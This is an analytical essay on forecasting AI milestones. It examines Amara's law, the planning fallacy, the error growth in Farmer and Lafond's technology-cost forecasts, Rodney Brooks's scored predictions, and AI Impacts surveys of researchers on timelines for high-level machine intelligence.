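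The choice matters for a seven-year forecast of AGI. Seven years is long on Licklider's scale, which is a reason to move the date earlier. The history of the Global Positioning System (GPS) suggests that the short run can last much longer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, made GPS his main example of Amara's law in an October 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. The first satellites went up in 1978 to help the US military aim its munitions, and the military first used GPS in combat in 1991. If those 13 years were the short run, a seven-year AGI forecast is also short-run, and its date should move later.

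### Obstacles to adoption and unplanned uses

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the economics behind the maxim, attributes the short-run error to obstacles that engineers don't see in the laboratory. The customer is usually an organisation whose departments have separate budgets and priorities. Even a clearly better product has to go through purchasing, compatibility checks and training, and staff who like their routines may resist it.

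The company VideaHealth, for example, sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but they bought the software for its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients to persuade them to get treatment they would otherwise have gone without. The company learned this only by dealing with dentists, and an early forecast is unlikely to allow time for that kind of learning.

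The column attributes the long-run error to the number of people who experiment with a technology after its release. MP3 compression made it easy to send music over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted this, but record companies had no licences or payment systems for it. After a few years of lawsuits and falling revenue, an observer could reasonably have called digital music overrated. Over the next two decades, Apple, Spotify and others worked out the licensing and subscriptions, and changed how people find music and pay for it. Nobody could have planned this, because no single person had the knowledge that all those firms and listeners gained by experimenting.

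GPS developed in a similar way. Runners now use it to record their routes, and operators of the US electrical grid use it to synchronise their equipment. Its early engineers had not imagined most of its present uses.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a few examples, and the column has no data on how often forecasters make this error. Neglected obstacles such as purchasing departments and office routines are a good reason to add time to a forecast of how many firms will use AI, but they give little reason to add time to one of what an AI system will be able to do in a test. They did not delay Google DeepMind's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example.

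### Misjudged growth

Another explanation for the long-run error is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series, shown as numbers or graphs, by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value, and instruction about exponential growth did not improve their answers.

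Such a bias could combine with early enthusiasm to produce both halves of Amara's law. For example, a quantity stands at 10 today, and a forecaster expects it to rise by 20 a year, reaching 10 + 20*t* after *t* years. It actually doubles every year, reaching 10 × 2^*t*.

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 too high |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 too high |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | 10 too low |
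| 4 | 90 | 160 | 70 too low |
| 5 | 110 | 320 | 210 too low |

The lines cross after about two years and eight months. The errors in the forecaster's predicted dates also change direction. She expected the quantity to reach 40 after a year and a half, but it took two years. She expected it to reach 320 after fifteen and a half years, but it took five.

She expected twice as much growth in the first year as there was, and she also expected growth to be linear. If she had got the first year right and forecast 10 + 10*t*, she would have been correct in year 1 and too low in every later year. Misjudged compounding therefore explains only the long-run underestimate in Amara's law. The short-run overestimate must have another cause, such as neglected obstacles.

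The example also depends on the quantity continuing to double. If the quantity stops at 160 in year 4, the forecaster's straight line passes 160 halfway through year 8 and is too high from then on. Brooks's essay gives a real case, the music storage of an iPod costing up to $400. It was 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. At that pace, a $400 iPod would have had 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year cost much more than $400 and had 256 gigabytes, because few people wanted to carry more than that. A straight line from 2002 through 2007 would have given 460 gigabytes for 2017, which is too high by a factor of less than two, while the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of 625.

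People who know about exponential growth bias can thus overcorrect for it. Whether a distant forecast is too low or too high depends on how long the growth lasts, and an experiment on intuition can't show how long it will last for a particular technology.

### Where the two maxims conflict

At the start of 2026, a forecaster expects one milestone in two years, at the start of 2028, and a harder one in fourteen years, at the start of 2040. If she multiplies both waits by 1.6, the factor by which the Waterloo students' theses overran on average, the dates become early 2029 and the middle of 2048. Amara's law also implies a later date for the first milestone, but it implies a date before 2040 for the second, and it doesn't specify how much earlier.

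She might try to respect both maxims by choosing 2029 for the near milestone and 2035 for the distant one. The gap between them would then shrink from twelve years to six, so she would be claiming that the second stretch of work will take half as long as she thought. This could be true if, for instance, AI systems speed up the research on their successors. But to believe it, she would need an argument about AI research rather than a general maxim about technology.

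The maxims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. The planning fallacy is about when people finish a project they have planned, while Amara's law is about how large a technology's effects are. Both could hold for GPS. The military system came close to cancellation several times in the 1980s, and its effects later exceeded what anyone had expected. No one in 1978 had predicted when runners would wear GPS watches, so there was no distant date to move earlier.

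Before applying Amara's law to a distant AI milestone, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the milestone is an effect of the technology or a technical achievement. "AI adds a tenth to the world's economic output" is an effect, and may well build up from uses nobody has thought of. "A machine can do any work a person can" is much closer to completing a research project. The failed twenty-year forecasts of the 1960s were for achievements like this. Their dates were too early, contrary to the long-run half of Amara's law, even though twenty years is a long horizon by Licklider's numbers or Gates's.

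### The hype cycle and the choice of examples

People often cite the hype cycle, a chart from the consulting firm Gartner, in support of Amara's law. In the chart, expectations of a new technology climb to a peak, fall into a trough of disappointment and then rise to a plateau as the technology becomes useful. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), a summary of Brooks's essay, treats the law and the hype cycle as two names for the same thing.

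The hype cycle describes how expectations change, whereas Amara's law compares expectations with what happened. Expectations can rise and fall sharply even when a technology arrives in the year the median forecaster predicted. The final plateau on Gartner's chart is also lower than the early peak, and that shape does not imply that early enthusiasts expected too little in the long run.

Another problem with the usual examples is that people choose them in hindsight from technologies that succeeded. Brooks names computing, genome sequencing, solar power, wind power and home delivery of groceries. His August 2026 blog post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, also lists some that people no longer talk about much, including blockchain, the metaverse, IBM's Watson and molecular machines. All the companies that tried to commercialise the Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast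 travel through tubes, have shut down. Someone who had responded to disappointment with these technologies by raising her long-run forecasts would so far have been wrong.

A record limited to successes can make even good forecasters look too pessimistic. If experts give each of ten new technologies a 20% chance of transforming an industry, and two of the ten do, the experts were perfectly calibrated. But a historian who studies only the two successes will find that nearly everyone had doubted them.

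A fair test of Amara's law needs forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, including forecasts about technologies that failed. Muehlhauser looked for such a record in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters were often too vague to check and rarely stated probabilities. It was also hard to tell whether an accurate forecast had taken any skill, because there was no simple method to compare it with.

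### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Forecasts of cost are easier to check than forecasts of effects, because industries publish prices for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple forecasting rule on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. Starting from a past year, they took the average rate at which a technology's cost had changed over the previous five years, extended that rate forward, and compared the result with the actual cost. They made 6,391 such forecasts, for one to 20 years ahead.

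In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount, the trend, plus a random shock. Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. The shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for all later years. The variance from this source is proportional to τ, the number of years ahead. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from only *m* past yearly changes, and she repeats any mistake in it every year. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large, and its variance is proportional to τ²/*m*. The expected squared error therefore grows in proportion to

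τ + τ²/*m*

The full formula also multiplies this by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shocks as well. This factor is the same at every horizon. With *m* = 5, the errors grow as follows.

| Years ahead | From shocks (τ) | From the trend (τ²/5) | Sum | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 |
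| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 9.1 |

The last column compares square roots because the sum is in squared errors. Beyond five years, most of the error comes from the trend, so a longer record helps. With 16 past changes instead of five, the sum at 20 years falls from 100 to 45.

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with an extra parameter fitted to the errors, and the corrected model matched the data well.

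Farmer and Lafond's results support neither half of Amara's law. They found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the forecasting rule predicted, but they had far less data for those horizons, and only some of the technologies had long enough records.

However, this tests a mechanical rule, and people may do worse. The rule works with percentages, so it avoids exponential growth bias. If people underestimate long-run change because they extrapolate in straight lines, the rule should not underestimate it, and it doesn't. The data also concern costs, which can fall for years before a technology has much effect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not become significantly cheaper over their whole record, but a forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known which ones to drop.

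Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. It is useful to compare with solar power because the two emerged at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. In 2013 dollars, the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, while nuclear electricity generally became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, and they did not become too pessimistic as time passed.

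Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows how wide a long-range forecast has to be to reflect its uncertainty. They used 33 yearly changes and a downward trend of about 10% a year. By their formula, the central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18. There was about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. One standard deviation equals roughly ten years of progress at the trend rate, so a forecaster could have the trend right on average and still miss the date of a given price by a decade.

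They compared the model's forecasts with two surveys of experts. In one, individual experts' ranges looked narrower than the model's, though the experts were forecasting the cost of electricity, not just modules. In the other, the experts' probabilities that modules would cost less than 30 cents per watt in 2030 were broadly similar to the model's, which was about 75%. The comparison suggests that some experts may have been overconfident about distant costs, but it can't show whether they expected too much progress or too little.

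Large errors in both directions can also look like a bias. Suppose an unbiased forecaster predicts that a quantity will reach 100, and it is equally likely to end at 50 or 200. The average outcome is 125, so someone who averages the raw errors will conclude that forecasters underestimate growth. The effect becomes stronger as the range of outcomes widens with the forecast horizon. The errors cancel out when they are measured as ratios.

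### Brooks and his dated predictions

Brooks wrote his 2017 essay against what he called hysteria about AI. One news story had claimed that robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years, and that the number of US grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing that work and that nobody had realistically demonstrated robots doing it. He thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again. He added that they were probably underestimating it in the long term, but he spent the rest of the essay on reasons why AI would take longer than people thought. He was also treating 10 to 20 years as the short run, a span over which, in Licklider's version, people tend to expect too little.

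Some of Brooks's essay has aged badly. He described the recent success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as an isolated event thirty years in the making. He allowed for more such events but said no law determined how often they would come. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that led to large language models, had been published four months earlier. Brooks also wrote that a program able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. This was true in 2017, and he gave no date for better programs, but AI systems could answer such questions about six years later.

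Brooks (2018) then made his scepticism testable by publishing, on 1 January of that year, a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that many of the events would not happen before a given year and that some would happen by a given year, and he marked a few "not in my lifetime". The table shows some of his verdicts up to the summer of 2026.

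| Prediction | Brooks's date | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Correct; the share in 2025 was under 8.5% |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early; Waymo was aiming for ten cities in 2026 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct; large language models, 2023 |
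| Chatbots with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Disputed; Waymo offered something similar in 2024 |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic", though readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He also keeps a list of twenty predictions by others, mostly car and technology executives, about when self-driving cars would arrive. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. This is good evidence that companies promised self-driving cars too early, and it fits both the planning fallacy and the short-run half of Amara's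 law.

The scoring is a weak point, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 fails only if the event comes too soon. If it happens in 2029, or never, the prediction is correct. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled seven more predictions early, in the summer of 2026. Six were of this kind, and he scored all six as correct, though he admitted that several were far too optimistic as guesses about when the event would happen. Predicting "not before 2100" for everything on the list would have scored even better. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check his calibration.

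Brooks has also had to decide what counts as a miss. Since 2024 Waymo has run a taxi service in San Francisco that he says looks and feels like the one he did not expect before 2032. He doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff can tell a car what to do when it gets stuck, and he puts such cases in a separate category called "hemming and hawing". A commenter in the online discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) complained that probably nothing Waymo did would qualify as self-driving by this standard. The commenter had heard that staff intervene once in a hundred miles or more, while Brooks believes they intervene every few miles.

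Brooks has a case, since companies in 2018 were promising cars that needed no such help, and the cost of the helpers affects whether the business can grow. He also applied the looser definition to his prediction about 50 cities, which made it easier for him to be wrong. But he was more generous to himself about his prediction of the next big thing, which called for something "beyond deep learning". In his 2026 scorecard, he describes large language models as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. A strict judge could say that deep learning was the next big thing, and that Brooks had underestimated it.

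Brooks's clearest successes are predictions about vehicles and robots, where companies have to build hardware and win over regulators and customers, while his scoring is most doubtful on predictions about what an AI system can do or appears to do. This pattern rests on a handful of predictions that Brooks judged himself, but it suggests that what people forecast may affect the direction of error at least as much as how far ahead they look. His eight-year record is too short to test the long-run half of Amara's law as he understands it.

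In *Four Time Scales*, Brooks argues that people forecast badly because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. By his estimate, a research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build within months. Even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and Linux, which dates from 1991, won over Microsoft only in 2012. Hardware is slower. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987, and Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Technologies such as home electricity and container shipping took more than 50 years of widespread use to reshape the economy.

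One reader objected that these cycles are getting shorter, especially with generative AI, and suggested they now take ten years rather than 20 to 50. Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake, thinking "this time is different", about every technology he had described. Those past mistakes are a reason to doubt the objection, but they don't show how fast adoption is now. Adoption may have sped up, though by less than enthusiasts claim.

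Brooks's time scales also allow for fast progress in capabilities. He says that once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a "gold rush" in which major improvements arrive about every six months. A forecaster who thinks AI is in such a period could accept his claims about adoption and expect the economy to take decades to change, but see no reason to lower her forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

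## Surveys of AI researchers by milestone, 2016 to 2024

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys with almost the same questions, asking hundreds of AI researchers for forecasts with dates and probabilities. Other people can score these forecasts, so they are easier to check than Brooks's predictions, which he scored himself and made without probabilities.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016 of researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the next two surveys. The summer 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778 from those and four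 other venues. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026.

The 2016 survey asked respondents when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if no lab chooses to. Each respondent saw only a few tasks, and the number of respondents per task rose from as few as 24 in 2016 to about 250 in 2023.

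The researchers who answer may think differently from those who don't. In 2016 Grace and colleagues left the survey's subject out of the invitation and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country between respondents and a sample of non-respondents, though the two groups' opinions may still have differed. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined the 2023 invitation because many questions seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics declined too, the dates may be too early. There could also be a bias in the other direction. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, which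 reported the 2024 results, says that only 10% of invitations led to a response, and that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about milestone dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the milestone's chance of being feasible to reach each one. The other half get three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the milestone will be feasible by the end of each. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both versions.

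The 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines outdo people at every task, differed between researchers who had to name years and those who had to give probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The researchers who named years gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The table compares a smooth curve through those three answers with the other group's median probabilities.

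| Years after the survey | Chance of HLMI, from the group naming years | Chance of HLMI, from the group naming probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

One group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and the other gave it a 50% chance within 40. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions. In all of its surveys, asking for probabilities has produced later dates overall. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight when it combines the answers.

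### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two forms, the analysts first turn each person's three answers into a full curve that gives a probability for every year. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. If a respondent gave probability *pᵢ* for *tᵢ* years ahead, and *F* is the gamma curve, the analysts choose *k* and *θ* to make

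Σ (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))²

as small as possible. For median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years work well. The curve then passes through 10%, 50% and 88%, close to the 10%, 50% and 90% that the respondents had in front of them.

The next step is to average all respondents' probabilities for each year. The date that newspapers quote is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the date the middle researcher would give. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40%, although two of the three think it unlikely.

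Averaging the years instead would be uninformative, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, among researchers who gave a number of years until a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

Adamczewski tested how much these choices matter. A gamma curve can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but not always the third. In one case it gave 99.98% for a date at which the respondent had said 90%. He replaced the gamma curve with a flexible curve that passes through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Taking the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean had a large effect, and so did merging the question about HLMI with the one about all occupations.

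| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 50% date is 26 years later than the widely quoted 2047, though both come from the same answers. His 2110 date for occupations also differs slightly from the 2116 that AI Impacts published. The median gives later dates than the mean at the start of the curve and earlier ones at the end, so it makes researchers as a group look surer of the timing. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is more confident that reports should show how much researchers disagree. By his method, the middle half of researchers gave full automation by 2048 a probability of anywhere from 1% to 60%.

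Merging the two questions into a single date is also debatable, because it hides the large difference between their answers, which may be the most informative result of these surveys.

### All tasks and all occupations

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
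| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI sometimes appears as 2060 because AI Impacts later changed its code and cleaned the data again, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint on the 2023 survey. With either figure, the forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

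The dates for automating all occupations should not be later than the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. Both definitions concern what is feasible, and since at least 2022 the wording has told respondents to ignore adoption. Yet in December 2024 researchers put HLMI 18 years away and the automation of all occupations 74 years away.

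Different people answered the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap and suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People may also picture physical work when they think of jobs, or may think about when employers will adopt the machines despite the instruction. The order of the questions may matter too. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last automated.

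The gap is unlikely to come mainly from a few obscure or physical jobs, because the 2016 forecasts for AI research show it too. The median wait for AI research to become automatable was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. The combined forecast for HLMI, which includes every task in AI research, was 45 years. Thinking about a particular job, even their own, seems to have made researchers notice difficulties that they overlooked when thinking about "every task". In the planning fallacy, by contrast, attention to detail leads people to overlook difficulties.

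Grace and colleagues also estimated the time to human-level performance in a third way. They asked respondents how much of the distance to that level their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another twenty. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for all occupations. The method does not account for acceleration, and an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

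Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecast much more than either correction that forecasters argue about, for overoptimism or for Amara's law. Multiplying the 18-year wait for HLMI by 1.6, as the record of student theses might suggest, moves the date to 2053, while changing the question from tasks to jobs moves it to 2098. Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years among those who had done their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who had done it in North America.

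### Asking the same people again

Most respondents were new each time, so a change in the results could come from different people answering. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 people from the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years to 57. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

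Zhang and colleagues also asked 296 researchers whom they had not contacted before when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their answers give a date of 2060. By the same method, the 2016 answers about machines that do every task give 2058, although the easier milestone should have the earlier date. Perhaps researchers had become a little more pessimistic by 2019, or perhaps they paid little attention to the definition.

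Their dates for some nearer tasks did move earlier. Zhang and colleagues report a 50% chance of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. But Grace and colleagues published 2049 for the same milestone in the 2016 survey, and the median answer of the people who named years was 2046. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each parameter of the fitted curves instead of averaging the probabilities, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The method of analysis can therefore move dates for distant milestones by a decade even when the survey answers are the same.

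### Scoring the 2016 tasks

The forecasts for narrow tasks provide better evidence because people can check them. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compares the median answers from 2016 with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counts as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so Levermore treats the tasks done by that date as feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

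He estimated that the researchers had expected AI to achieve about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and judged that it had achieved ten. A few days after publishing, he reversed two judgments when readers objected. He stopped counting the video game StarCraft as achieved, because an AI system had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best, and he accepted that AI could explain its moves in a game. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The table sorts the tasks in his revised version by the probability the researchers had given them.

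| Probability given in 2016 | Tasks | Judged done |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are about what well-calibrated forecasters would get, though 32 tasks are too few to show more than rough agreement. A Brier score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. Levermore also shuffled the dates among the tasks once, at random, and the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea which tasks would come first.

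He then rescored the forecasts as if the researchers had made every wait longer or shorter by the same factor.

| Change to every wait | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

This directly tests the two corrections. Someone worried about the planning fallacy would have lengthened the predicted waits in 2016, and someone who thought people underestimate technology over five or more years would have shortened them. Either change would have made the forecasts worse. The test doesn't show whether lengthening the short waits and shortening the long ones would have helped, because Levermore changed them all together, and in 2023 it was too early to tell whether most of the milestones with long waits would be late.

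His rounding makes the scores less reliable than they look. The researchers had named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being done, and he used the highest of these probabilities whose year had passed by the cut-off. If they gave a task 10% after five years and 50% after ten, he scored it as 10%. Six tasks that he judged done got 10%, and they account for about 70% of the total error. The researchers' median for all six was ten years. Dividing that by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is still past the cut-off, so the shorter forecasts scored no better on these tasks even though they were closer.

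A fairer method is to draw straight lines between the researchers' three dates and read off the probability at five and a half years. This gives a Brier score of about 0.22 for the original forecasts, 0.23 with waits 1.5 times longer and 0.25 with waits 1.5 times shorter. The original forecasts still do best, but only slightly better than those with longer waits.

The result also depends on one person's judgments. Levermore did not accept that AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. When a reader pointed to newer evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, he calculated that counting the essay would raise the researchers' score to 0.24 and both of the 1.5-times scores to 0.29. Changing one more judgment in this way could have made the researchers no better than someone who always said 50%. The ten tasks are also not independent, since progress in language models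 accounts for several of them.

Levermore scored only the answers of people who had named years. The other group was first asked for the chance that each task would become feasible within ten years. That period ended in summer 2026, and those answers can be scored without rounding. The 15 tasks with a median wait of ten years allow another simple check. About half of them should have become feasible by summer 2026, and Levermore had already counted six in 2023. If only one or two of the other nine have become feasible since, those medians were about right.

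Whether a task came early or late depended a good deal on its subject. Eight tasks had a median forecast within the five and a half years. AI achieved four of these: winning at poker, grouping unfamiliar images, sorting lists and answering factual questions. It did not achieve the other four, which were folding laundry and three kinds of video game. The six tasks that came early were mostly about language and code, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. This fits Brooks's record, which was better on robots and vehicles than on software.

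Some tasks may have been late only because nobody tried them. The researchers were 90% sure that AI would be able to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022. Levermore thinks this had not happened mostly because no leading lab had made a serious attempt. The researchers were forecasting what labs would be able to do, but Levermore could score only what labs had done, so his method makes the forecasts look more optimistic than they were.

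### The same questions in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts separately and called them "just right". By his count, the researchers' median was too early for six tasks and too late for six, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. He counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, the year the researchers had forecast.

Alexander then looked at the 2022 answers. Grace and colleagues had kept all the old tasks, even those AI had already done, so that the surveys would be comparable. The table gives his figures for some of these tasks.

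| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Achieved, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers where no answer is definitely right | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
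| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |

The 2022 respondents put the poker milestone five years away, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion three years earlier. Alexander's judges ruled that the image grouping and Python milestones had been achieved in 2021, but the respondents gave later dates for both. Seeing an old achievement on a list of future ones may have made people doubt their understanding of the question. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it achieved five more tasks, which the respondents had predicted would take four to ten years.

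Alexander counts nine tasks that were done earlier than the 2022 medians and none that were done later. No task could have been late when he wrote in 2023, because the earliest median was 2024. The researchers had given eight of the nine early tasks less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. If each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance, we would expect about three to be done so soon. One unexpectedly good model can produce several such misses at once, but that doesn't explain why the researchers expected poker to take until 2027.

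Alexander's explanation is that a waiting time can express how hard a problem seems. A researcher who thinks a problem is hard but within reach might say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first forecast is about one year early and the second about five years late, though the same reasoning produced both. The data partly support him. Over the six years between surveys, the median task's predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept to their waiting times, and not at all if they had kept to their dates.

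This weakens the case for the 2016 forecasts. If researchers predict similar waits whenever they are asked, they will be accurate in the years when progress happens to match those waits. Levermore's finding that no correction helped may be true only of 2016 to 2023. The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander estimates that the correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2.

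Researchers do react to events. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later dates for 11, and the average date was one year earlier. If respondents had given the same number of years as in 2022, the average date would have moved more than a year later. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, the dates were later than in that first survey, even though the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 14 years earlier. Looking only at the HLMI date would wrongly suggest that researchers had come to expect everything sooner.

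### Mathematics

The biggest revisions were in mathematics. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for an AI system to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027. The median date for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, 26 years before the original Putnam date, although the Olympiad is for younger students and its problems need less advanced mathematics.

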